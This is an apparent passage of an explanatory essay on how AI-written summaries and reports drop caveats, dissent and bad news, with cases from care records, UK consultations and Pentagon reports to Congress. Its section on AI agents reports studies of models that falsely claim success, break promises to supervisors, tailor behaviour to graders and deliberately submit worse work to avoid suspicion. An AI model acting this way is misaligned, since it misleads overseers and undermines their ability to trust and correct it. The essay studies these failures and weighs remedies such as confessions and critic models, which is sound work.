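The low scores exaggerate the problem. Even the least certain of the simulated predictions had most of its 100 probabilities within about 14 points of the center. A model that never called one "completely uncertain" was therefore arguably right, but it lost points for not using the term. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the probabilities instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood. Giving the models the key statistics directly did not help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words, not in the arithmetic. An office that already has the numbers can avoid this difficulty by printing them.

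None of these tests asked a model to forecast a real event, so they can't show whether the probabilities themselves deserve trust. An agency would need roughly 64 forecasts made at "80 percent" to distinguish a system whose predicted events happen 80 percent of the time from one whose predicted events happen 70 percent of the time. With that many forecasts, the expected random variation falls to about 5 points either way, which is half the gap between the two systems. Shipping delays and election results would supply enough cases within a year or two, but invasions would not. A good record on shipping delays is little evidence that a system can forecast invasions.

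Continuous updating could also repeat the Curveball mistake automatically, by raising the estimate each time a website repeats an old claim. The Cipher Brief proposes attaching a source to every item, which helps if the system can tell that two items share an origin.

Exact figures can also look more solid than they are. A dashboard that moves from 61.3 to 62.8 percent overnight invites the reader to see a trend in what may be noise, and Kent abandoned his 11-step scale to avoid much the same mistake. A number therefore needs its reasons beside it:

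> We put the chance of a closure at about 60 percent, up from 35 percent in May. One new source accounts for the whole increase, and we have not been able to check it.

Software can recalculate the figure in the first sentence every hour. The reader learns from the second how much that figure might change tomorrow, and writing it requires the kind of judgment on which even GPT-5.4 did poorly.

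## Consultations and care records: dissent and needs that summaries leave out

A model can drop caveats from all documents equally, but its omissions can also fall mainly on one group of people or one side of an argument. Someone who checks summaries one at a time is unlikely to notice this unevenness. Social care records are a good place to look for it because councils offer help according to need, and the records shape a manager's first impression of how urgent a case is.

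### The same care notes for a man and a woman

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real notes on 617 older people from a London council. In each note, a social worker described one person's needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman had an LLM write a second version of each note that changed only the person's gender, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. He discarded any pair whose versions differed in sentence or word count. Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both released in 2019.

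Llama 3's summaries showed no gender differences on any measure, while Gemma's showed the most. Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 percent more about mental health. It wrote "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. Its summaries of women more often began by describing "the text", which takes up space without telling the reader anything about the person. These pairs each come from notes that were identical except for gender:

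| Summary of the man | Summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |
| "Unable to access the community" | "Able to manage her daily activities" despite mobility and memory problems |
| Has "no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent" |

Gemma rarely invented illnesses. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary included a diagnosis that was not in the notes. The differences therefore came mostly from Gemma leaving out or softening women's problems.

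"Health complications" is a true description of delirium and a chest infection, but a manager with more requests than carers may put the man's case first. Rickman did not test this on care managers, so the effect on care is an inference. A home visit could correct the first impression, although he thinks it optimistic to expect a full correction. The average differences are also modest, so many pairs were probably similar. Both of the newer models are now old, but the contrast between them still matters to a council choosing a tool, because a good result for one model is little evidence of how another will perform. The summarizers of company filings also tilted in different directions.

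### Why changing one detail works

Most ways of grading a summary need a reference to compare it with, and experts would argue about what the ideal summary of a care record contains. The swap test avoids that argument. It asks whether the model meets a condition called counterfactual fairness, which in this case is

P(summary | these notes, man) = P(summary | these notes, woman).

The probability of any given summary should be the same whichever gender the notes give. Both summaries may be poor, but if only one mentions a broken neck, the difference must come from gender or chance, because both versions of the notes describe the same injury. A model can write two different summaries of the same text, so a single pair can't show which it was. Over hundreds of pairs, random differences largely cancel out.

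A model that never mentions anybody's pain would pass the test. The test also doesn't work where gender properly matters, so Rickman excluded notes about domestic violence and mastectomies. Counting words can miss a rare but damaging sentence. BART's summary of one woman included the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the matching summary of a man. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is too few to rule out chance, but the sentence could still affect how staff treat her.

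Other offices could use the same method with little effort. A planning department could give its summarizer the same objection twice, signed once by a tenants' group and once by a developer, repeat this with a few hundred objections, and count how often each version appears in the summaries.

### How the UK government sorts public responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone can comment on a proposed policy, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. A government team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to sort them. The official record, DSIT's *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a series of LLM prompts that:

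1. classify each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal;
2. list the topics that come up in batches of responses;
3. merge similar topics into a much shorter list;
4. reword the topics neutrally;
5. mark which topics each response mentions.

In the current version, officials review the list before the last step. They end up with a count of the responses that raised each topic, and can open the originals.

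An objection can lose its content in the third and fourth steps. For example, a hundred people might complain that a new benefit form is too long, while three blind people write that their screen-reading software can't open it. Merging could put both complaints under "difficulty of the form", and rewording that neutrally as "experience of the form" would then hide that some people can't apply at all.

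Consult saves a lot of time and money. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government has opened a waiting list for Consult and plans a full rollout across government in 2027, according to its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026).

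### How closely Consult agrees with people

The published evaluations rely mainly on the F1 score, which measures how far two sets of labels overlap. For one response it is

F1 = 2 × shared themes / (themes from Consult + themes from the reviewer).

If Consult marks themes A and B and the reviewer marks A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. The evaluators average this score over all responses. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger consultation about disability benefits.

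| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Where the evaluators measured both, Consult agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. In the benefits evaluation, this is partly because reviewers corrected labels that Consult had already filled in. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73 percent of responses. If two reviewers did this independently, both would leave the labels unchanged only 53 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73), so they would agree with each other less than with Consult unless they often made identical changes. Careful reviewers would make identical changes to an obvious mistake, so the result is still some evidence for Consult, but the median review took 19 seconds, so the reviewers may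 not have been careful.

Evidence from another ministry suggests that people may agree with an AI tool more when they start from its output. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a separate tool against two sets of human labels. The tool scored 0.75 against people who had labeled the responses without seeing its output, and 0.93 against people who had corrected its output. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the output may not explain the whole gap.

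Consult's first results were also much weaker on answers that came through an organized campaign about the benefit changes. It scored 0.42 and 0.46 on these against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with a single reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. Such a large jump with the same tool suggests that the score depends heavily on the list of themes, the reviewers and the sample.

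### A missing objection and a nearly perfect score

Suppose 10,000 people respond to a plan for a flood barrier, and 50 of them warn that it would cut off the ambulance route to a hospital. The tool misses this theme every time but labels everything else perfectly. If each of the 50 also mentions one common theme, their responses score 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, and the average is

(9,950 × 1 + 50 × 0.67) / 10,000 = 0.998.

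In a consultation, one warning about ambulances may matter more than a thousand complaints about the view. The F1 score can't reflect this because it gives every response the same weight.

The evaluators' other main check has the same gap. They compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes, and found that a theme's position differed by only half a place on average in the benefits consultation. They left out any theme that fewer than 5 percent of responses raised, because a few labels can move a rare theme many places. This makes sense for a ranking, but the comparison therefore contains no evidence about rare objections. Reviewers also marked 4.5 percent of answers, about 3,200, as raising something not on the list. Incubator for AI reasonably concludes that no common theme was missing, but those answers could still contain something as serious as the ambulance route.

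In the Scottish evaluation, Consult mislabelled some responses whose points weren't on its list of themes. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which had recorded people with an unlisted reason as giving none. The reviewers admitted that they had sometimes used "Other" by mistake or for general negativity. They also found that most of the missing themes were in a longer list that Consult had produced at the start, and had disappeared when the list was shortened. Keeping the long list beside the short one would be an easy remedy.

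Most of the mistakes that reviewers corrected were omissions. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. In the benefits consultation, they added nearly three times as many as they removed. This may be partly because people assign themes more generously than Consult does.

The Department for Transport's tool looks specifically for rare themes, which it calls "golden insights". In the blind test it still found only about 75 percent of the themes that people had identified. The department therefore has officials read a random sample of responses and add what is missing. How many they need to read depends on how rare the theme is. If a share *p* of responses raise it, a sample of *n* responses will miss it with probability

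(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Officials need to read 59 randomly chosen responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a theme that 5 percent of people raise. To have the same chance of seeing the ambulance warning, which 0.5 percent raise, they need to read 598. Because random reading is so much slower at finding rare themes, an office could look for those by having an LLM pick out the responses that fit the list worst and giving them to a person to read.

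Officials still read some responses themselves instead of leaving them all to the tool. The Independent Water Commission (2025) had policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. This protects the views of organizations better than those of members of the public who fill in a web form. For one open question with 361 answers, the commission's summary lists only the top five themes, the least common of which appeared in 9 percent of answers. A point that 30 people made would not be on that list. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's list of its evaluations, reports that officials still had to read all 800 responses to a smaller consultation on digital inclusion to write the full report.

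### When the sources disagree

Consult counts opinions, but a written summary also has to describe how they conflict. Lei and colleagues found in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (2024) that earlier summarization systems exaggerated the majority's side and neglected the minority's. The pattern has continued with LLMs. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model's summary represented the self-described minority less well than it represented everyone else. Some of this may be reasonable, since a short summary should give less space to a view that few people hold. But a summary becomes misleading when it omits the view or changes "most people" to "people".

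One possible remedy is to work out where the sources disagree before any model starts writing. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews. An LLM first recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about aspects such as the script and the pacing. A formula then found the set of verdicts with the smallest combined distance from all the critics' verdicts, and an LLM put the result into prose. For comparison, the researchers had models fuse the reviews directly into a summary. Another LLM graded from 1 to 10 how well each summary preserved the critics' disagreements:

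| Model | Fuse the reviews directly | Merge the verdicts first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Merging first improved the weakest models' summaries but made those by GPT-5, the strongest, worse on this measure. One reason may be the way merging handles disagreement. Suppose seven critics praise the script and three dislike it. If the formula adds up the distances between each possible verdict and the critics' opinions, it will choose "good script" because only three critics disagree with it, and their view is dropped before the summary is written. Passing on the seven-to-three split, with each side's reasons, would avoid this.

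A decision-maker would need to know who dissented as well as how many did. In the Iraq estimate, "most agencies" held one view of the aluminum tubes, but the dissenters included the government's main nuclear experts.

### Rival explanations in a table

In intelligence work, a dissenting view is often a different explanation of the same facts. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seems to fit. He set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list all the reasonable explanations and all the important evidence, and then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. Here is an invented example, using the patrol boats in the Vell Strait and some new evidence:

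| Evidence | Norland will close the strait | Spring exercise | Hunt for smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven patrol boats are at the strait | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| A port official describes a closure order | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Tanker companies have had no warning | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
| The boats return to harbor every night | inconsistent | consistent | inconsistent |

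Analysts read across the rows to see which evidence separates the explanations. The boats, the most striking item, do not help because they fit all three (their likelihood ratio is close to 1). Analysts then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, because a wrong explanation can also have plenty of evidence in its favor. Here they favor the exercise, which has one inconsistency, while the other two explanations have two each.

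Next, analysts ask what would change if an item were wrong. Without the report that the boats return at night, each of the three explanations has one inconsistency, so an exercise no longer fits the evidence better than the others. A briefing that reads "The boats are probably there for an exercise" should therefore mention the other explanations and how much its conclusion depends on that one report.

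The experimental evidence on whether the method improves judgment is mixed. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favor their existing belief, but only among those without professional experience in analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in the method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Making each analyst's probabilities add up properly and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61 percent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps, so poor use may explain part of its weak results.

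The marks are also crude. "Inconsistent" might mean that an explanation makes the evidence slightly surprising or nearly impossible, and counting the marks treats both alike. But even if the table doesn't improve the analyst's own judgment, it lets a reader find the row on which the conclusion depends and ask about it.

### Can an LLM supply the dissent?

An LLM can fill in such a table in seconds, or add a paragraph of alternatives to any briefing. This helps only if the alternatives could expose a mistake in the main judgment. Suppose a model overlooks the spring exercise in 20 percent of its briefings. With a second, independent check that has the same failure rate, both would miss it in 4 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If the second check fails whenever the first does, the figure stays at 20 percent, but the added paragraph makes the briefing look more thorough. A model that writes alternatives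 to its own draft is likely closer to the second case, since it has the same training and works from the same text.

Using different models does not guarantee independent answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models which side should win in court cases that had divided the judges. The models agreed with each other more often than with the court. One explanation in the paper is that they all read the same five-paragraph summary of each case, which may have favored one side. If so, a second model needs the original documents. The models tested are old, but a newer one would need the documents too.

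A vote among models can even hide conflicting evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), LLM judges assessed claims with evidence on both sides. When they could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", a single judge took a side 84 percent of the time on one dataset, and a majority vote of three judges took a side 89 percent of the time. Usually all three had taken a side, so there was no dissent to override. On a second dataset, voting made no difference. Letting a judge answer "conflicting" cut the rate to about 10 percent. An office that asks a model to weigh rival explanations should therefore let it answer that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

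Generated objections are also a poor substitute for real ones. *DOCKET* (2026) compared claims that LLMs wrote about proposed US regulations with claims from actual public comments. Only 15 to 20 percent of each model's claims made the same point as any real claim, though some of the others may have been useful points that nobody had raised. Where the models and the public addressed the same point, the models agreed less with labor commenters than with other groups. This gap appeared with every LLM used to judge the matches, but its size varied greatly. An agency that used a model to anticipate objections might therefore be least prepared for workers' objections.

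An office can borrow Rickman's method to test whether its model assesses alternative explanations independently of the draft. It gives the model the same evidence about the Vell Strait twice, once with a draft that predicts a closure and once with a draft that predicts an exercise, and asks each time how well the evidence supports each explanation. The ratings should match. If the model rates the closure as well supported with the first draft and poorly supported with the second, it is following the draft, and its list of alternatives gives the decision-maker no independent check.

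## Reports to overseers: the Pentagon and Congress, AI agents and their supervisors

A senator who reads the Pentagon's report on a missile program is checking on the Pentagon as well as the missile. Similarly, an engineer who reads an AI agent's account of a day's coding is checking on the agent as well as the code. In both cases the author knows far more than the reader and may benefit from looking good, or may have been trained in a way that makes it act as if it did.

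### How the Pentagon uses AI to write to Congress

In a public conversation at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on June 12, 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, cited a yearly report to Congress as an example of what staff can do with GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models. Staff could "load all the papers onto it," he said, and it would draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to the transcript, *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026).

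The number of these reports that Congress requires rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that Rogelberg (2026) cites in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*. If AI saved 195 hours on each of the 1,400, the department would save 273,000 hours, or a year's work for about 130 people. But Michael's numbers were an illustration, and the department doesn't seem to have published any measurements.

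Another official, Jacob Glassman, had told a similar story in April. A team that had lost staff owed Congress a report, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". A week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). They may have been right, because an LLM can process papers that a short-staffed team would only skim, and a report written this way is probably more useful to Congress than no report. But the team was judging its own work, and people can mistake polish for quality, as the readers of the report on the Chinese ship apparently did. Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier editions.

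Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December 2025. He was probably using "every day" loosely, since Glassman's April count of 1.2 million separate users would include people who had tried the portal once. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August to the portal, which had started with Google's Gemini.

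The interviewer asked Michael about hallucinations and about staff who might rely on the model instead of thinking for themselves. He answered that there are risks in everything, that the department has written policies and guardrails, and that 50,000 people had taken an hour of training with Google. That is about one user in thirty. He compared the rules to those for a web browser and did not describe any check on reports before they go to Congress. Hsu (2026), in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, also found it unclear how the department checks the reports for accuracy. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, writes that staff are expected to review the output, but that expectation doesn't specify who reviews the draft or what they compare it with. Someone who reads a page in two minutes would need the whole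 five hours to read 150 pages of source papers.

Congress does not appear to have responded to the AI-written reports themselves. Its recent proposals deal with AI at the Pentagon more generally. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would set up a program to report and track AI incidents in the department. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI among the subjects of the 2027 drafts. The incident program might catch an invented fact in a report to Congress if somebody noticed and reported it, but it is much less likely to catch a report that merely leaves out bad news.

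### When the office under review holds the papers

Michael described this use of AI as taking over "human drudgery" and leaving judgment to people. But whether a person or an AI drafts the report, drafting includes judging which of the year's problems Congress should hear about.

Suppose a program office has to report on a new radar. It can slant the report by leaving a test report out of the papers it uploads, asking the model to "emphasize progress", or deleting a paragraph from the draft. It can also do none of these and instead ask for several drafts, then send the one it likes best. If the model omits a failed test from one draft in five without being told to, the chance that at least one of ten drafts omits it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

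Congress sees only the final version. How much should a report that mentions no failure reassure it? Say that one radar program in five has had a serious failure, which is odds of 1 to 4. A writer with no stake in the program would mention the failure 90 percent of the time, and the program office would mention it 30 percent of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 if the outsider wrote the report and 0.7 if the office did:

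1/4 × 0.1 = 0.025, or about a 2 percent chance of a failure;

1/4 × 0.7 = 0.175, or about 15 percent.

The outsider's silence is good evidence that the radar works, but the office's silence lowers the chance of a failure only from 20 to 15 percent. A committee that reads both kinds of report the same way will be badly misled by one of them.

Offices wrote their own reports to Congress long before AI, so most of this problem is old. But with AI, fewer people read the source documents. When a report took two hundred hours of staff time, several people knew what was in the file, and any of them might have objected to an omission or answered a question at a hearing. A team that spends an afternoon editing an AI draft may not know that it leaves out a failed test.

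AI could also make these reports more candid. An LLM has no career at stake in the radar program, so its first draft may include problems that a program manager would have played down. The instructions and the first draft also leave a record. If Congress asked for both, and for a list of the papers that the office uploaded, its staff could see what the office left out of the final version, much as the Senate committee did when it compared the Iraq estimate with the white paper. If the staff also had the papers, they could ask another model a different question, such as what went wrong this year. Some papers will be classified, but committees have staff with clearances.

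Congress also has sources that the program offices don't control, though some of them have shrunk. The Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress made independent by law, reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. A letter from the office of Senator Warren (2026), a Democratic critic of the administration, cites a GAO finding that a 2025 reorganization cut the test office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports another GAO finding, that the department's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. When Congress hears less from testers, its view of a weapon depends more on what the program office chose to upload.

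### What AI agents say about their own work

AI agents are LLMs that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. They usually finish with a short report, and a supervisor who directs dozens of them may read little else. Because the agent does the work, has the log and writes the report, the supervisor depends on the agent even more than Congress depends on the program office.

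Developers have measured how often these reports are false. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, reports how often two models, both now old, misled users about coding tasks they could not complete. The older model, o3, did so in about 47 percent of cases and GPT-5 in about 17 percent. In ordinary ChatGPT use, an automated monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged 4.8 percent of o3's answers as deceptive and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. Impossible tasks give a model unusually many chances to claim a false success, so the figures from ordinary use are a better guide to what a supervisor would see. Even at 2.1 percent, someone who reads 50 reports a day would get about one misleading report daily.

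### Why training can reward a flattering report

Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader is often a program or another LLM, and it can base its scores only on the information it receives.

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it claims success and the grader believes it, it gets 1 point. If the grader catches the false claim, it gets 0. If it admits the failure, it gets *r* points. When the grader catches a share *q* of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − *q* on average, so it scores better than the truth whenever

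1 − *q* > *r*.

With *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, for example, a false claim scores 0.5 and the truth scores 0.2. Training strengthens whatever scores higher, so it favors the false claim even if nobody wants flattering reports and the model has no plan.

Raising *r* is one way to change the balance. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. That may explain part of the improvement over o3, although the two models differ in many other ways.

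A model could learn a simple habit of sounding successful, or it could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the second. A model that serves its users behaves identically to one that serves its grader as long as users and grader want the same thing, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

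They did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers used training rather than just putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

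The models then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but they could not both keep the promise and finish the task. The researchers compared two versions of o3 from a single training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
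|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Without any of the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so by default it acted much as if finishing the task was what counted. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, but still planned to make the promise and break it, and did so without telling the supervisor. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The documents again had a small effect on the early version and a large one on the late version.

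Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader's style grew during training, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the documents instead contrasted the preferences of users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version had just become better at absorbing documents.

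These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the 87 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a released model breaks promises. The promise test also resembled scenarios in the documents, which may have enlarged the effect. The change during training is the more important result, because developers are doing more reinforcement learning and an agent's report to its supervisor is the kind of text that a grader reads.

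### Mistake, flattery or intent

Suppose an agent repairs a payroll program and reports that all the tests pass, when two of them fail. It may have misread the output, or it may have learned that reports of success score well. Or it may have noticed the failures and worded its report to make the supervisor believe the tests passed, which is enough to count as "intent to mislead" here. A single false report is consistent with all three explanations, but more evidence can help distinguish them.

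| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent reports false failures about as often as false successes | Mistakes |
| Nearly all false reports favor the agent, whatever it believes about its grader | A habit left by training |
| False reports become more or less common with what the agent believes the grader rewards | Flattery aimed at the grader |
| The agent's working notes record the failure, and it takes extra steps to hide it | Intent to mislead |

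The behavior in the last row is the rarest. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This behavior is the most telling in the table because a confused model would have no reason to make its own work worse.

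Flattery learned in training can also be intentional. In the transcript of the broken promise, the late version of o3 described its own plan as "explicit deception". Its tendency to side with the grader probably came from training, but it also represented the truth and acted to conceal it. "Learned flattery" describes the origin of a behavior and "intent" describes what the model is doing at the time, so the question of which one it was may have no answer.

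A model's written reasoning is useful evidence but an incomplete record of its thinking. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. Models can also recognize a test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences as an evaluation and sided with the user.

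The cause of an inaccurate report makes no difference to the people whose pay is wrong, but it does affect the remedy. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes but might flatter more skillfully, so flattery calls for a different reward in training. If an agent is hiding failures on purpose, its supervisor should read the logs instead of relying on its reports.

### Confessions

To get the truth from a model, OpenAI has tried having it write a second report, called a "confession," after its main answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The confession lists what the instructions required, how well the answer complied, and where the requirements were ambiguous, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

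*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the informant keeps the proceeds of the crime. A model that cheated on the task can keep the full reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In the formula above, the model no longer has to give up the 1 − *q* that a false claim earns in order to confess.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran 12 evaluations. In one example described by The Decoder, the model had to write sentences of set lengths. It put wrong numbers like "(12)" after the sentences instead of counting, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the required counts. Across the tests, the model broke a rule and then hid this in its confession in 4.4 percent of cases.

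A supervisor needs to know what share of the model's violations go unconfessed, but 4.4 percent is the share of all tests in which the model both broke rules and concealed it. If the model broke rules in half the tests, it concealed about 9 percent of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of the tests, it concealed 44 percent. The tests were designed to provoke misbehavior, so the truth is probably closer to the first case.

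In a more encouraging result, a model trained with a weak grader became better at fooling the grader in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate. Supervisors most need a second account in this situation, because ordinary reports are likely to get worse. OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, since the untrained model already confessed fairly often when asked.

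Confessions are also unreliable when the model is mistaken. OpenAI found that most wrong confessions came from honest confusion. A model that misread the payroll tests will misreport them in its confession too. The findings on o3 suggest another possible weakness. A model that tracks its grader may confess because it believes confessions are rewarded for honesty, and it might stop if that belief changed. Nobody appears to have tested this by changing a model's beliefs about how its confessions are scored.

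A confession from the AI would help Congress only if Congress received it. An AI drafting a report on the radar might attach a note saying that it was told to emphasize progress and that the draft omits two failed tests. But the note would go to the program office, which could delete it. The AI also couldn't mention a test report that the office never uploaded.

### Critiques by a second model

Another remedy is to raise *q*, the share of false claims that get caught, by giving the reader a critic. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead, the harder case for an overseer. However, the critiques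 seemed to leave out some of the models' relevant knowledge about an answer's faults.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended this work to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, human judges preferred the AI critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Both studies used models that are now far behind current ones, and neither tested reports as long as a program office's.

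In the grader example, if a critic raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.75, a false claim of success would still earn 0.25 on average, slightly more than the 0.2 for admitting failure. Admitting failure would earn more if the developer also raised its reward, *r*, to 0.3, so a developer may need to make both changes. A supervisor who can't retrain the agent can still use a critic to choose which reports to check by hand, alongside a random sample.

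The critic needs the source material as well as the report. The summaries in the 2022 study came with the original texts, and a coding agent leaves a log of every command it ran, so a second model can check whether the payroll tests passed. A congressional committee usually has only the finished report. A critic could point out that the radar's failure rate is missing, and the committee could then ask for it, but the critic could not find the failed test.

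## How to audit a summary against its sources

An auditor with the source documents can find the failed test that a committee with only the finished report would miss. The audit should follow a fixed order, with the sources read before the summary, because what the summary includes and emphasizes is likely to influence how someone who reads it first interprets the sources.

1. Write down the question that the reader has to answer.
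2. List the facts in the source that bear on that question, before anyone on the audit sees the summary. Mark a fact as critical if losing it could change the answer.
3. Trace each claim in the summary to a passage in the source.
4. Score coverage, the share of the important content that survives.
5. Compare how firmly the summary and the source state each claim.
6. Check whether claims that seem to support each other have one origin, and whether the source's alternatives and dissent survive.
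7. Give the summary to some readers and the source to others, and compare their decisions.

### A tunnel after a fire

In this invented example, a transport minister must decide whether to reopen a road tunnel to all traffic on March 1, after a fire. Engineers have written a forty-page report, and an LLM has reduced it to one page. The auditor lists 20 facts that bear on the decision and marks five as critical.

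| Critical fact in the report | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The new fans will likely clear smoke fast enough | Yes |
| All the escape doors passed inspection | Yes |
| The fan tests burned a car, not a truck | No |
| Both test reports come from the company that sold the fans | No |
| The fire service objects, and suggests admitting only cars at first | No |

The other 15 facts are ordinary, such as the cost of the new lighting. The summary includes ten of them, which brings its total to 12 claims, and the auditor finds a supporting passage for each. Precision, the share of the summary's claims that the source supports, is 12/12, or 100 percent.

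For coverage, the auditor gives each critical fact a weight of 3 and each ordinary fact a weight of 1:

(2 × 3 + 10 × 1) / (5 × 3 + 15 × 1) = 16/30, or 53 percent.

Coverage of the critical facts alone is 2/5, or 40 percent. The audit should report this figure separately because, unlike the overall score, it doesn't depend on the choice of weights. With a weight of 10 for critical facts, the overall score would be 46 percent instead of 53.

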